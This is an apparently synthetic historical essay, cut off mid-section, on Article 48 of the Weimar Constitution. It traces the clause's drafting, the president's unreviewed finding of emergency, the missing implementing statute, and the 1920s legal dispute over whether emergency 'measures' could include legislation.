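# Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution: how emergency powers became routine government, and what follows for separating declaration from use

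## The Weimar Republic, its offices and the text of Article 48

Article 48 was the emergency clause in the constitution of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that governed Germany from 1919 until Adolf Hitler's dictatorship replaced it in 1933. When public safety and order were in serious danger, the clause allowed the Reich President, the directly elected head of state, to take the measures needed to restore them, to call in the army and to suspend seven basic rights temporarily. The president both judged that an emergency existed and used the powers, and needed a minister's signature but no prior vote of parliament.

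Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president from 1919 to 1925, used Article 48 heavily. Kurz (1992), in *Demokratische Diktatur?*, counts 104 of his decrees under it, excluding those that only repealed earlier ones. Ebert used them against armed risings and in the economic crisis of 1923, and few historians doubt that he meant to preserve the republic. His successor, Paul von Hindenburg (1925–1934), was a former general who distrusted democracy. After 1930 Hindenburg's decrees increasingly replaced legislation, and one in February 1933 suspended civil liberties across the country and became a legal foundation of the Nazi regime.

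### How the republic began

By the autumn of 1918 Germany had lost the First World War, and sailors mutinied against orders to go on fighting. On 9 November Emperor Wilhelm II abdicated, and rival politicians of the moderate and radical left each proclaimed a republic (Universität Leipzig chronology). A provisional government, the Council of People's Deputies, took power, dissolved the old parliament and governed by executive order. Stibbe (2024), in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years*, describes this government as a kind of dictatorship outside the constitution. Its orders introduced women's suffrage and the eight-hour working day. Democrats in Germany were therefore ruling by decree before the Weimar constitution regulated the practice.

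On 19 January 1919 voters elected a National Assembly, which met in the town of Weimar because Berlin was too unsettled. Ebert took office as president in February. The Assembly adopted the constitution on 31 July by 262 votes to 75, and Ebert signed it on 11 August. Hugo Preuss, a liberal jurist whom Ebert had put in charge of the interior ministry, had written the first drafts or, as Lehnert (2023) puts it, at least coordinated their wording. The new state kept its old name, Deutsches Reich, so "Reich" in the title of an office means "national".

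### President, chancellor, parliament and Länder

*Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1919), the constitution as printed in the official law gazette, gave the power to make laws to the Reichstag, the national parliament. Men and women over twenty elected the Reichstag for four years by proportional representation. It made most decisions by simple majority.

The chancellor led the cabinet, set the general lines of policy and answered to the Reichstag for them. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, chancellors were expected in 1919 to come from the majority party or coalition.

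Germany was also a federation. Its member states, the Länder (singular Land), had their own parliaments and governments, and their officials carried out most national laws. Prussia alone held about three-fifths of the population. The Länder could object to a law through the Reichsrat, a second chamber of delegates from the Land governments. The Reichstag could override the objection by a two-thirds majority, and the president then had to publish the law or put it to a referendum. The Reichsrat had no role under Article 48. Disputes between the Reich and a Land went to a constitutional court, the Staatsgerichtshof. Under Article 19 the president enforced that court's judgments, so he would have had to enforce any ruling against himself.

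Voters elected the president directly for a seven-year term and could re-elect him. The president commanded the armed forces, represented Germany abroad, and appointed officials and officers. Many people at the time thought a state needed someone to perform the functions of a monarch, and the framers created the presidency partly for that purpose. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* uses the word *Ersatzkaiser*, "substitute emperor", and describes the office as a deliberate counterweight to parliament.

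### The five paragraphs of Article 48

In paraphrase, the clause runs as follows.

1. If a Land fails to meet its duties under the constitution or national law, the president can compel it to do so with the help of the armed forces.
2. If public safety and order in the Reich are considerably disturbed or endangered, the president can take the measures necessary to restore them and, where required, intervene with armed force. For this purpose the president may temporarily suspend, wholly or in part, the basic rights in Articles 114, 115, 117, 118, 123, 124 and 153.
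3. The president must inform the Reichstag without delay of every measure under the first two paragraphs, and must lift a measure if the Reichstag demands it.
4. Where delay would be dangerous, a Land government can take provisional measures of the same kind within its own territory. It must lift them if the president or the Reichstag demands it.
5. A national law is to settle the details.

The seven rights are personal liberty (114), the inviolability of the home (115), the secrecy of post, telegraph and telephone (117), freedom of expression (118), peaceful assembly (123), the right to form associations (124) and property (153). Article 114 also entitled a detained person to learn by the next day who had ordered the detention and why, and to object to it. A president who suspended it therefore removed the main protection against imprisonment without trial. The list left out other rights,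 including equality before the law (109). *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* (Endo 2024) reports Preuss's later comment that nobody could be certain the seven would cover every practical need, but that the Assembly would hardly have accepted a power to suspend the entire chapter on basic rights.

The second paragraph sets a condition but no procedure for determining whether it is met, so the president did not have to declare an emergency before acting. Parliament never passed the law that the fifth paragraph provided for.

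Paragraph three, on parliament's control, was stronger in the drafts of January 1919. Kurz shows that these required the president to seek the Reichstag's approval without delay and to withdraw the measures if the Reichstag refused it. Under the final text of August, the president only has to report the measures, and the Reichstag has to demand their withdrawal. This changed what happened when parliament could not agree. A measure would have needed majority support to survive under the January wording, but under the final text it survived unless a majority formed against it, and a Reichstag of many parties might have no majority either way.

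The clause gained its other parts during drafting. The January version contained no list of rights. A committee representing the Länder added the power to suspend rights, and the February drafts also included a promise of a later law. The provision for Land governments came from the deputies Clemens von Delbrück and Konrad Beyerle. According to Endo, they meant it for when a Land could not reach the national government in time. Bavaria used it in July 1922 to resist a national law for the protection of the republic. Preuss wrote in 1923 that if the Assembly had foreseen this, it would have worded the paragraph differently or dropped it.

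### The articles that worked with it

Article 50 required the chancellor or the responsible minister to countersign every presidential order, including orders to the armed forces, for it to be valid. Whoever countersigned took responsibility for the order. The Reichstag could enforce that responsibility under Article 54, which required the chancellor and ministers to have its confidence and each of them to resign if it withdrew that confidence by an express vote.

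But Article 53 gave the president the right to appoint and dismiss the chancellor. How much the countersignature restrained a president therefore depended on whether the chancellor's support came from the Reichstag or from the president. A chancellor with a solid majority in the Reichstag could refuse to sign, and a president who dismissed him would struggle to find a replacement it would tolerate. A chancellor without a majority owed the post to the president and had little reason to refuse. The constitution permitted such a chancellor because it required no opening vote of confidence. A government could stay in office until a majority voted it out.

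Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag, "but only once for the same reason", and required a new election within sixty days. The Deutsches Historisches Museum points out that the president could use this power when the Reichstag was about to pass a vote of no confidence or demanded that emergency measures be lifted.

The Reichstag could act against the president personally in two ways, both hard to use. Under Article 43 it could, by a two-thirds majority, ask the voters to remove the president, who could not exercise the office while the vote was pending. If the voters refused, the president counted as newly elected and the Reichstag was dissolved. Under Article 59 the Reichstag could impeach the president before the Staatsgerichtshof for a culpable breach of the constitution or of national law. A hundred deputies had to sign the motion, and it needed the same majority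 as a constitutional amendment: two-thirds of all members had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote in favour.

Preuss regarded the duty to lift measures on demand as legally enforceable through Article 59. On that reading, a bare majority of the Reichstag could demand that the president lift a decree, but if he refused, the Reichstag needed a two-thirds vote to take the matter to court.

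### What the clause replaced

Before 1919 German emergency law was military law. Article 68 of the imperial constitution of 1871 allowed the Kaiser to declare any part of the country in a state of war if public safety was under threat, and the Prussian state-of-siege law of 4 June 1851 set out the consequences. (Bavaria had its own equivalent.) The Kaiser used this power on 31 July 1914, and no minister had to countersign. Regional army commanders, the deputy commanding generals, received sweeping police and censorship powers and could suspend freedom of assembly and association, the inviolability of the home and the protection against arbitrary arrest. Formally, one person declared the emergency and others used the powers, but this division didn't restrain anyone because the Kaiser appointed the commanders and they answered only to him.

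Stibbe stresses that the commanders still could not alter the constitution or override the rights of the Reichstag and the states. Late in 1916 the Reichstag won a complaints procedure and a military court to hear appeals against detention without trial, but the court rarely, if ever, ruled in favour of the person complaining.

The army's powers existed alongside an economic dictatorship, which is less well known but probably more useful for understanding Article 48. On 4 August 1914, the day it voted the war credits, the Reichstag passed an enabling act, a law by which a parliament delegates its lawmaking power. The act delegated power to the Bundesrat, an unelected council of the princes' and city-states' governments, dominated by Prussia. For the duration of the war, the Bundesrat could enact any legal measures it thought necessary to mitigate economic harm. It had to report them to the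 Reichstag at the earliest opportunity and rescind them at the Reichstag's request.

By December 1915 the Bundesrat had issued about 250 economic decrees, some of which cancelled or amended laws that the Reichstag had passed in peacetime. No deputy moved to lift a decree in a full sitting of the Reichstag, and such requests were very rare in committee. Deputies complained instead that the decrees came too slowly. Ernst Bassermann, leader of the National Liberals, told the house in March 1915 that measures on food stocks had arrived far too late. The Social Democrat Eduard David and Matthias Erzberger of the Catholic Centre Party wanted to give the same powers to the chancellor, who could act faster.

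The 1914 act required the government to report its decrees to parliament promptly and rescind them if parliament asked. The third paragraph of Article 48 contains the same safeguard in nearly the same words. Whether or not the framers copied it, they had four years' experience of it, during which parliament hardly ever used it. This is weaker evidence against the safeguard than it may seem, because the wartime majority agreed with most of the decrees and wanted more of them. The war years therefore do not show what would happen if parliament objected to a decree that the government was determined to keep.

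### Why the framers wanted a strong clause, and what worried its critics

Preuss gave his reasons most fully in an essay of 1923, which Endo summarises. The revolutionary government had been unstable, with civil war threatening at home and the crisis over the Treaty of Versailles threatening from abroad. Preuss concluded that Germany needed a constitutional order quickly, and within it a government that could make decisions as freely as possible. He saw the emergency power as a means of protecting the constitution, and thought the normal separation of powers should not stop the president and cabinet from acting at once in a moment of danger. He wrote the essay in another year of acute crisis, which may have influenced his account of what he had wanted in 1919, but the events of 1919 fit it well enough. The Assembly was elected a week after troops had crushed a communist rising in Berlin,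 and there was more fighting in the city in March.

The other aim was to take emergency power away from the generals. Preuss wanted a modern replacement for the siege law, and a decisive majority of the Assembly supported him, as did prominent Social Democrats such as Wolfgang Heine and Carl Severing, both strong opponents of the old law. According to Stibbe, the war had taught the parties of the centre that a temporary dictatorship on terms set by parliament was preferable to full powers for the military. The constitution partly reflected that lesson by requiring a minister's countersignature even for military orders, which the Kaiser had been able to issue without one.

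Article 48 did not settle who would exercise the emergency powers in practice. It allowed the president to use the army, and in the republic's first months commanders often exercised the powers themselves. In March 1920 the army refused to defend the government against a right-wing coup, the Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch, and afterwards some commanders used extraordinary tribunals to sentence communist insurgents in the Ruhr to death. Ministers and senior officers did not agree until 6 April 1920 that executive power under Article 48 should as a rule stay with the civil authorities.

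Members of the Assembly worried that a president might abuse so wide a power. According to the constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt, whose 1924 account of the debates Endo follows, they were told that a minister would have to countersign, that the Reichstag could have any measure lifted, and that a national law would soon define the conditions and limits of the power. Schmitt considered the last assurance the most important. The Assembly thus accepted a very broad clause partly on the understanding that it was provisional.

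The most pointed attack on emergency force that year came from Hugo Haase, leader of the Independent Social Democrats, who stood to the left of Ebert's party and voted against the constitution. Haase criticised the government's conduct rather than the wording of the draft article. In March 1919 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, had ordered troops in Berlin to shoot captured insurgents on the spot. Haase argued that not even martial law could justify this, because its proceedings, however hasty, still gave the accused a right to present evidence and a defence. The men who gave such orders were committed republicans who believed they were saving the state, so his complaint did not depend on a hostile president coming to power. At the end of July 1919, Preuss hoped that the constitution would guard Germany against dictatorship by either the extreme left or the extreme right.

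### Chronology, 1919–1933

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January 1919 | Voters elect the National Assembly |
| 11 August 1919 | Ebert signs the constitution |
| 26 September 1923 | Ebert declares a nationwide military state of emergency |
| 8 December 1923 | The Reichstag passes the second of that autumn's two enabling acts |
| 26 April 1925 | Voters elect Hindenburg president |
| 27 March 1930 | The cabinet of Hermann Müller resigns |
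| 18 July 1930 | The Reichstag annuls an emergency decree by 236 votes to 221; Hindenburg dissolves it the same day |
| 14 September 1930 | The Nazi Party makes large gains in the Reichstag election |
| 20 July 1932 | Hindenburg issues the emergency decree against the government of Prussia |
| 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor |
| 28 February 1933 | Hindenburg signs the Reichstag Fire Decree |
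| 23 March 1933 | The Reichstag passes the Enabling Act |

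## How an emergency was found to exist

The second paragraph of Article 48 allowed the president to use emergency powers when there was a considerable danger to public security and order, so he did not have to wait for violence to break out. The word "considerable" was the only measure of how serious the danger had to be.

The phrase "public security and order" also defined the ordinary work of the police, but constitutional lawyers gave it a different scope in Article 48. *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung* (Messer 1988) sets out the usual reading. It was narrower than police law in that the trouble had to be exceptional in extent and intensity and had to affect the constitutional order. But it also covered breakdowns in economic and social life, or in the bodies that governed the state, which were outside the remit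 of the police. On that reading, a currency crisis could meet the condition, and arguably so could a parliament's failure to pass a budget.

Preuss came to dislike stretching Article 48 in this way. In an essay of May 1925, which Endo summarises, he compared it with the emergency-decree power in the old Prussian constitution. The Prussian power existed to relieve a state of need in general, whereas Article 48 existed only to restore security and order. Preuss insisted that nobody should ever read Article 48 broadly, because a clause written to protect the constitutional order would then undermine it. Article 48 also lacked a safeguard of the older kind of power, which a government could use only while parliament was not in session. The president could find an emergency even while the Reichstag was sitting and able to legislate.

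In 1924, Schmitt suggested a different kind of limit. In his view, the constitution as a whole determined what counted as normal, and therefore as order, so a president could not abolish one of the constitution's own institutions on the ground that it endangered order.

### Who judged, and on what evidence

The president decided whether an emergency existed, and the constitution set no standard of evidence for that decision. In practice, much of the information came from inside the government. Early in 1920 a presidential decree created a permanent office in the interior ministry, the Reich Commissioner for the Monitoring of Public Order, to watch political extremists in all eighteen Länder. In a report of 18 November 1923, which Stibbe quotes, the office said that keeping order had become less a matter for the police than "a question of politics itself". The officials who knew most about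 the unrest were thus telling the government that their reports could not settle whether an emergency existed.

In April 1920 the interior minister replaced the defence minister in signing emergency decrees alongside the chancellor and the president. The ministry that collected the evidence of danger therefore also supplied one of the signatures. The president had to inform the Reichstag of the measures he took, but not of the evidence behind them.

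The grounds for declaring an emergency could be very mixed. When Ebert declared the nationwide emergency of 26 September 1923, Bavaria had just installed the ultra-conservative Gustav von Kahr as state commissioner without consulting Berlin, and there were rumours of communist unrest in Hamburg and central Germany. Hyperinflation was wrecking the economy, and the government had just given up passive resistance to the foreign occupation of the Ruhr. Few people would deny that this was an emergency. But Ebert did not have to specify which of these things was the danger, and the omission mattered because within six weeks the army had moved against the left-wing governments of Saxony and Thuringia, while the defence minister, Otto Geßler, took no comparable action against Kahr.

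A Land government that used the fourth paragraph decided for itself, in the same way, that an emergency existed. The framers had meant this power for a Land cut off from the national government, but Hamburg used it when it could still reach Berlin by telephone. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, an index entry to the Reichstag's records for 1924–1928, shows that Hamburg's senate banned two newspapers and all Communist Party meetings on 26 August 1927. The senate lifted most of the ban on a trial basis a week later and repealed the decree on 3 October.

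### Acting without a declaration

Messer quotes Section 3 of the Prussian siege law of 1851, which required the authorities to proclaim a state of siege to the sound of a drum or trumpet, notify the municipalities, put up notices in public places and publish the news in the press. Chancellor Gustav Bauer confirmed in October 1919 that the siege laws had expired when the new constitution came into force. The duty to proclaim an emergency expired with them, and Article 48 did not replace it.

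Preuss defended this in 1923, writing that the president did not need to impose a state of emergency first because he was "always and permanently" competent to act in case of danger. Preuss considered emergency rule as constitutional as rule under the separation of powers. He also adopted Schmitt's comparison of dictatorship with self-defence, in which one side acts because the other has stopped obeying the law. The comparison explains why a declaration seemed unnecessary, since nobody expects a person under attack to give notice before hitting back. It fits an armed rising well enough, but a currency crisis much less, because there is no attacker and there may be time for a vote.

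The two procedures differed as follows.

| Step | Siege law of 1851, applied under the 1871 constitution | Article 48, second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Threat to public safety in the federal territory | Considerable disturbance of, or danger to, public security and order |
| Who judged | The Kaiser, at his discretion | The president, at his discretion |
| Second signature | None | Chancellor or responsible minister |
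| Announcement | Drum or trumpet, notice to municipalities, posters, newspapers | None required for the emergency itself |
| Parliament | No vote | No prior vote; a report on every measure without delay |
| Who then acted | Regional army commanders | The president, through whatever measures he ordered |
| End | A formal act | No general act; the president lifted measures one by one |

Under the siege law, finding that an emergency existed was a separate and visible step, but under Article 48 the president made that finding by using the power. The public had to infer the finding from the measure. The decree against Prussia of 20 July 1932 gives as its ground only the restoration of public security and order in that Land, and mentions no riot, place or date.

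No single act opened the emergency, and as a result none closed it. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand* for the Reichstag of 1928–1930 lists a decree of 2 August 1928 in which Hindenburg lifted four leftover measures. One had set up extraordinary courts in March 1921, during a communist rising in central Germany. Another, from November 1923, dealt with medical care under the sickness insurance funds. The decree on courts had stayed in force for more than seven years, most of them fairly quiet.

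The old proclamation did not guarantee a short emergency. The Kaiser's state of war of July 1914 was formally proclaimed and still lasted more than four years. In Bavaria it continued after the monarchy fell and ended only on 4 November 1919. Messer thinks the republic needed the flexibility to act without a formal announcement because it was in crisis for so long and so often, although he notes that two leading commentators of the period, Gerhard Anschütz and Richard Grau, criticised the lack of formalities. But a proclamation does give parliaments, courts and newspapers a single dated public act to dispute. Without one, opponents of Article 48 measures had to dispute them decree by decree.

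In the first paragraph of Article 48, the framers of 1919 also let the president both decide whether a Land had failed in its duties and compel it to comply. Under the constitution of 1871, the Bundesrat made that decision and the Kaiser carried it out. Prussia's dominance of the Bundesrat weakened this division, since the Kaiser was also king of Prussia, but a collective body still had to make the finding before anyone could send troops.

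### Whether the countersignature supplied a second judgement

Messer warns against talk of a "presidential dictatorship" because the president could not legally decide on an emergency alone; a chancellor or minister had to countersign. But the president had more power than the chancellor, since he could replace a chancellor who refused to sign. If the president rejected a chancellor's measure, the chancellor could only resign.

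The constitution also did not require the whole cabinet to agree. In the autumn of 1923 the Social Democratic ministers resigned because the army had marched into Saxony but not into Bavaria. Their resignation did not change the policy, and troops moved into Thuringia on 6 November.

A minister who countersigned an emergency measure was responsible to the Reichstag for it, but this meant little while the Reichstag was dissolved. Schmitt pointed out in 1924 that the standing committee, which oversaw the government after a dissolution, could neither pass a vote of no confidence nor have a measure lifted.

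In the presidential cabinets the chancellor often wanted the decree himself, so any independent judgement had to come from the president. Chancellor Franz von Papen asked Hindenburg for the decree of July 1932 against Prussia and then countersigned it. Its first section appointed the chancellor as Reich commissioner for Prussia, with power to remove the Prussian ministers. Papen's signature was the check on the president's finding, but it is hard to call it a second judgement when the decree gave him the powers. The case for a second judgement is stronger under Ebert, when most chancellors depended on the Reichstag.

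### How far the courts would look

The national government relied on both of the first two paragraphs of Article 48 to justify the decree against Prussia. In its judgment of 25 October 1932, the Staatsgerichtshof treated the condition in the first paragraph, that Prussia had neglected its duties to the Reich, as a question of law. The judges went through the government's accusations one at a time and found no breach. The second paragraph required a considerable disturbance of public security, and the court held that the president could decide at his discretion whether there was one.

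According to Messer, the court justified the difference by history. Under the empire, lawyers had treated the Bundesrat's finding against a state as a legal question and the Kaiser's finding of danger as a matter of discretion. The republic's elected president therefore inherited the Kaiser's freedom from review. The Kaiser's discretion had at least come with a duty to proclaim, but the court either did not consider this or did not let it change the result.

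The president's discretion had two limits. He could not base a decree on considerations unrelated to restoring order, and he could not order measures that plainly went beyond that purpose. In July 1932 Nazis and communists were killing each other in the streets, and the court held that the condition for using emergency powers was obviously met. After that, the test of motive did little to restrict him. Prussia alleged that the national government had agreed with Hitler beforehand to replace Prussia's leading officials, but the judges did not decide whether it had. Messer thinks such an agreement unlikely, and also agrees that political aims do not make a decree an abuse if it serves to restore order as well. That rule is defensible, but it allows a president facing a real disturbance to pursue almost any other purpose at the same time, provided that the measures do not obviously go too far.

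The validity of a decree could also come up in a criminal trial. The Reichsgericht, the highest ordinary court, ruled on the decrees of 26 September and 8 November 1923 in a judgment of 19 January 1925, more than a year later. Archivportal-D's *Artikel 48 der Reichsverfassung*, a catalogue of Reich Chancellery files, records the subject of this judgment but not its outcome. The Staatsgerichtshof was quicker in 1932, but its final judgment still came three months after Papen had taken over the Prussian government.

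### The statute that never came

The national law promised in the fifth paragraph was the obvious place to settle all this. It could have defined what counted as a considerable danger, required a public declaration or set a date for measures to lapse.

In 1923 Preuss did not yet want the statute that Article 48 called for. He argued that the rest of the article applied directly without it. He thought the restrictions a statute would bring might be desirable in calmer times, but he expected that the government would soon have to use its emergency powers in the most ruthless way imaginable to hold Germany and the republic together.

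Other lawyers were less patient. Early in 1924 Arnold Freymuth, a senior Berlin judge, published "The missing law on Article 48". That April Schmitt told the association of German constitutional lawyers in Jena that the constitution was unfinished without the statute. He said the National Assembly had held unlimited power until the constitution took effect, and had left the president something close to a remnant of that power because the times were abnormal. He considered this tolerable as a stopgap, but warned that if the statute were delayed indefinitely, every institution and control in the constitution would lose its meaning and the constitution itself might fall apart.

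Endo notes the legal scholar Anna-Bettina Kaiser's objection that this turns the hierarchy of norms upside down, because it makes the constitution depend on an ordinary statute to be complete. The lawyers at Jena mostly rejected Schmitt's broad view of what the president might do in the meantime, but they agreed with him that the statute was urgently needed.

By 15 May 1925 Preuss, who died that October, had changed his mind as well. He now called the statute the next thing needed and wrote that the "highly questionable" practice of recent years proved its urgency and showed which abuses it had to stop. He wanted to delete the fourth paragraph. Endo attributes the change to the conflict with Bavaria in 1923 and to Hindenburg's election, held less than three weeks before. The timing makes the second explanation plausible, since in 1923 Preuss had been asking for freedom of action for a president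 he trusted.

The Reichstag took up the demand and twice voted to call for the statute, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index for 1924–1928. The first vote came with the interior ministry's budget for 1925, and the second came later, on a motion by the Social Democrat Hermann Müller and others. The government replied to both. By 1926 the Reich Chancellery had separate papers on the implementing law, and on 22 November Hindenburg wrote to Chancellor Wilhelm Marx about it. Archivportal-D lists this letter only by date and subject. The entry shows that the president involved himself in the question, but it doesn't show what he objected to or justify blaming him alone for what followed.

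No statute followed Müller's motion. *Der Notstand in den letzten Jahren von Weimar* (Blomeyer 1999) opens its account of how presidential government arose in 1930 with the failure of an attempt to limit the second paragraph of Article 48. Hindenburg was president throughout, but the Reichstag was partly responsible for the failure. Müller himself led the government from 1928 until March 1930, and no statute was passed in those years either. In 1930 the Reichstag adopted another resolution asking for a statute, again attached to the interior ministry's budget, and in July Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag.

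Messer doubts that the missing statute was a serious failing of the republic, because a law might have restricted the emergency power too tightly for the crises Germany faced. This concern is fair, since a government that cannot deal with a putsch lawfully will probably deal with it unlawfully. But the concern applies mainly to limits on what the president could do. A duty to declare the emergency, state the grounds and renew the finding after some weeks would have left the president free to act on the first day. It would also have given the Staatsgerichtshof a more recent standard to apply than the Kaiser's practice, though it is unclear whether the judges would have used it against Hindenburg.

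Without a statute, people had to argue about the conditions afresh whenever a government wanted to use the clause. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index for 1928–1930 lists several speeches in 1930 on the legal conditions for using Article 48, and a memorandum on the subject that State Secretary Curt Joël had written for the cabinet. The Chancellery's files for the same year contain an opinion by a Professor Dorn on the use of Article 48 and the dissolution of the Reichstag, and one by Schmitt, dated July, on whether the president could issue decrees in place of finance laws. The constitutional lawyer Richard Thoma wrote an opinion, which the file dates to October, on whether the emergency decree of 26 July 1930 was constitutional.

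## How "measures" came to include legislation, 1919–1925

The clause of Article 48 that gives the president power to take "measures" does not mention legislation. In 1921 Schmitt held that these measures could never be laws. By July 1930, when he wrote his opinion on using decrees in place of finance laws, presidents had been making law under Article 48 for ten years.

### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

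Schmitt took the word "dictatorship" from the Roman republic, where the dictator was an official with exceptional powers for an emergency. In a 1926 article, translated in the journal *Endnotes*, he defined dictatorship as the use of state power, free of legal constraints, to overcome an abnormal situation such as war or civil unrest. He distinguished two types, as he had in his book *Die Diktatur* (1921).

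A commissarial dictator receives his powers under an existing constitution and uses them to restore the conditions it needs to work normally. He may set legal barriers aside, but the constitution stays in force. A sovereign dictator acts after the old legal order has gone, and uses unrestricted power to create a new one. Schmitt's usual example was a national assembly after a revolution, such as the one at Weimar until its constitution took effect. A revolutionary party could also rule this way, claiming to act for the people until they were free to express their will. The party itself would decide when they were free.

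Schmitt considered the president's power under Article 48 a clear case of commissarial dictatorship. In 1921, as Endo reports, he concluded that the president's measures were always purely factual and could be neither legislative nor judicial acts. On this view, a president could send troops into a town but could not change the law there. One practical reason for drawing the line there is that troops leave when the fighting is over, whereas a law applies until somebody repeals it.

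Preuss adopted Schmitt's two categories in 1923 but derived broader presidential powers from them. He agreed that the president could not amend any article of the constitution. In a particular case, however, he thought the president could, without violating the constitution, disregard the obstacles posed by the seven listed rights and by the normal division of powers. Because that division gives lawmaking to parliament, Preuss's reading left room for the president to make law.

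### What ministers said the word meant

Ministers read "measures" broadly from early on. In March 1920 the National Assembly debated the decrees Ebert had issued in January. *Der deutsche Föderalismus. Die Diktatur des Reichspräsidenten* (Anschütz, Bilfinger and colleagues, 1924), the proceedings of the lawyers' meeting at Jena, quotes the two main contributions. A deputy named Cohn called on every member of the constitutional committee to confirm that nobody had meant more than outward steps to restore order, chiefly the use of troops when the police were too weak. The justice minister, Eugen Schiffer, said that the clause did not restrict the kind of measure, so it covered legislation and administration as well as physical action. The only limit he accepted was that the president could not suspend the constitution, apart from the listed rights, because the president's own power rested on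 it.

Cohn had some support from the drafting history. Preuss's draft had used the word *Anordnungen*, "orders", and Schmitt later suggested that the Assembly may have replaced it with "measures" on purpose. But governments followed Schiffer's reading. In October 1923 the *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung* published a semi-official statement that the president could repeal laws, make new ones and take economic and financial measures. The Reichsgericht also described the president's power as almost unlimited as long as parliament had not passed the promised statute.

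### The dispute at Jena

By the time the constitutional lawyers met in April 1924, some politicians had gone much further than Schiffer. Newspapers reported in March that Kahr had told a Munich court it was "well possible" to suspend the entire constitution under Article 48. Beyerle told the Reichstag the same month that people had seriously considered letting the president issue a new constitution as an emergency measure. Heinrich Triepel, who opened the meeting, compared the authorities' recent treatment of the constitution to a frightened horse bolting across a pottery market.

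Most lawyers held that the president could interfere with the seven listed rights and with no other article. They reasoned that the framers would have had no reason to list seven rights if he could interfere with the others as well. Schmitt and Erwin Jacobi, a professor at Leipzig, argued in the two main papers that this reading was wrong.

They began with what presidents had done. Some of the earliest decrees set up extraordinary courts, although Article 105 promised everyone a hearing before the lawful judge and was not on the list of rights the president could suspend. Other decrees closed shops and businesses, which affected the freedom of trade in Article 151. When Ebert transferred executive power to army commanders, they gave orders to Land officials. Military districts did not follow Land borders, so Thuringia was governed from Stuttgart and Hamburg from Stettin. Hardly anyone called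 these measures unconstitutional, although the usual view implied that they all were.

Schmitt next argued from the rules on legislation. Article 68 and the articles after it set out how laws were to be made. A second lawgiver with equal authority would change those rules, which were also not on the list of seven rights. So a lawyer who believed that the president could interfere only with those seven rights had to deny him the power to issue any decree with the force of law. The lawyer could not reply that Article 48 authorised such decrees, because the extent of that authority was in dispute.

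Schmitt still had to explain the list of articles. In 1921 he had thought the clause contradictory, because it made no sense to let a president attack towns with poison gas and then tell him that he could allow officials to ban newspapers. In 1924 he reconciled the clause's two sentences by distinguishing between suspending an article and departing from it in a particular case. If the president suspends press freedom, every authority is released from it until further notice. If he bans one newspaper himself, he departs from the article once and it continues to bind everyone else. Schmitt argued that the list limited only suspension, so the president could depart from other articles too if the situation required it. Jacobi called such a departure a *Durchbrechung*, a breach that leaves the article in force. *Die Diktatur* had contained nothing like this distinction, but it came close to what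 Preuss had written in 1923.

*The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) calls this a "doctrine of derogation", under which the president could override rule-of-law provisions to save the political substance of the constitution. The article also treats the two papers as an attack on legal positivism, which required lawyers to keep legal norms strictly separate from politics, so on this reading the disagreement was partly about method.

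Most of the speakers in the discussion rejected the new reading. They said that government statements proved little because they contradicted one another, and that a practice could itself be unconstitutional. They also objected that Land governments had the same powers under the fourth paragraph, so Schmitt's reading would let them dismantle nearly the whole national constitution. One speaker described Article 48 as the old state of siege in republican form, which strengthened the police against individual rights but did not change the organisation of the state.

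The majority had more trouble accounting for the army commanders. Its speakers replied that Article 48 made an exception to the division of powers between Reich and Länder, and that a president who could send troops could surely take the lesser step of giving orders to officials. This reply concedes an exception that the list does not mention, and once lawyers infer one exception from the power to use force, it is hard to say where they should stop.

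The majority also accepted that Article 48 implied a power to issue emergency decrees within the limits of the constitution. So in 1924 neither camp denied that the president could change ordinary laws. They disagreed about which articles of the constitution bound him when he did so. Almost no one still raised Cohn's 1920 objection that measures were not laws.

### The limits that Schmitt and Preuss proposed

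Schmitt did not think the power was boundless. Besides the rule that the constitution itself determined what counted as order, he proposed two limits.

One limit protected the bodies that Article 48 needed to function: the president, a national government answerable to parliament, and the Reichstag. The president could not extend his own term, delay an election beyond the sixty days or reduce the number of deputies. Schmitt added that the president could not even take away the deputies' free rail travel. The governments and parliaments of the Länder had no such protection. Endo finds the promise about elections hard to believe because Schmitt took part in the government's emergency plan of 1932.

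The other limit came from the word "measures". For Schmitt, a measure was a response to a particular situation. Its content depended on what that situation required, and it could not apply indefinitely. Court judgments and new principles of family or inheritance law were therefore not measures. The president also could not use Article 48 to declare war or adopt the annual budget, because the constitution required a formal law for both.

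This limit was weaker than it looks. Schmitt accepted that a measure could be a general order that bound officials and citizens as a law did. He denied that the president had a general power to make provisional laws, but thought that most emergency decrees were only measures and that the president could issue measures with the same content. Endo, drawing on Anna-Bettina Kaiser, concludes that Schmitt had changed his position of 1921 to fit what governments were doing. It was also unclear who would enforce the limit. Jacobi denied that courts could examine whether a decree was necessary. Some speakers would have let courts intervene against obvious abuse, where a measure had no connection with its supposed purpose.

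Jacobi's better remedy was to take lawmaking out of Article 48. He accepted that governments needed a way to legislate provisionally, and wanted a constitutional amendment to provide one. The gravest emergency powers, such as military rule and special courts, would be available only in conditions like war or rebellion, and only after a formal declaration. A currency crisis would therefore have come under different rules from an armed rising. But he doubted that Germany was calm enough for such restrictions, since a limit the government could not observe would do the law no good.

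In May 1925, Preuss warned against any broad reading of the clause and dropped his earlier language about disregarding constitutional obstacles. He now insisted that the president could not repeal or suspend any article outside Article 48's list, or hand his powers to the army, as Ebert had done. Yet Preuss judged decrees by their purpose rather than their legal form, and he still thought that Article 48 covered every conceivable measure needed to restore order, including those that normally belonged to other bodies.

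### From riots to currency rules

Many early decrees fitted even Cohn's reading. The authorities kept Leipzig under successive states of siege from April 1919 to March 1920, and Ebert used the clause across whole regions during the Ruhr rising. In March 1920 he also used it to remove ministers in Thuringia.

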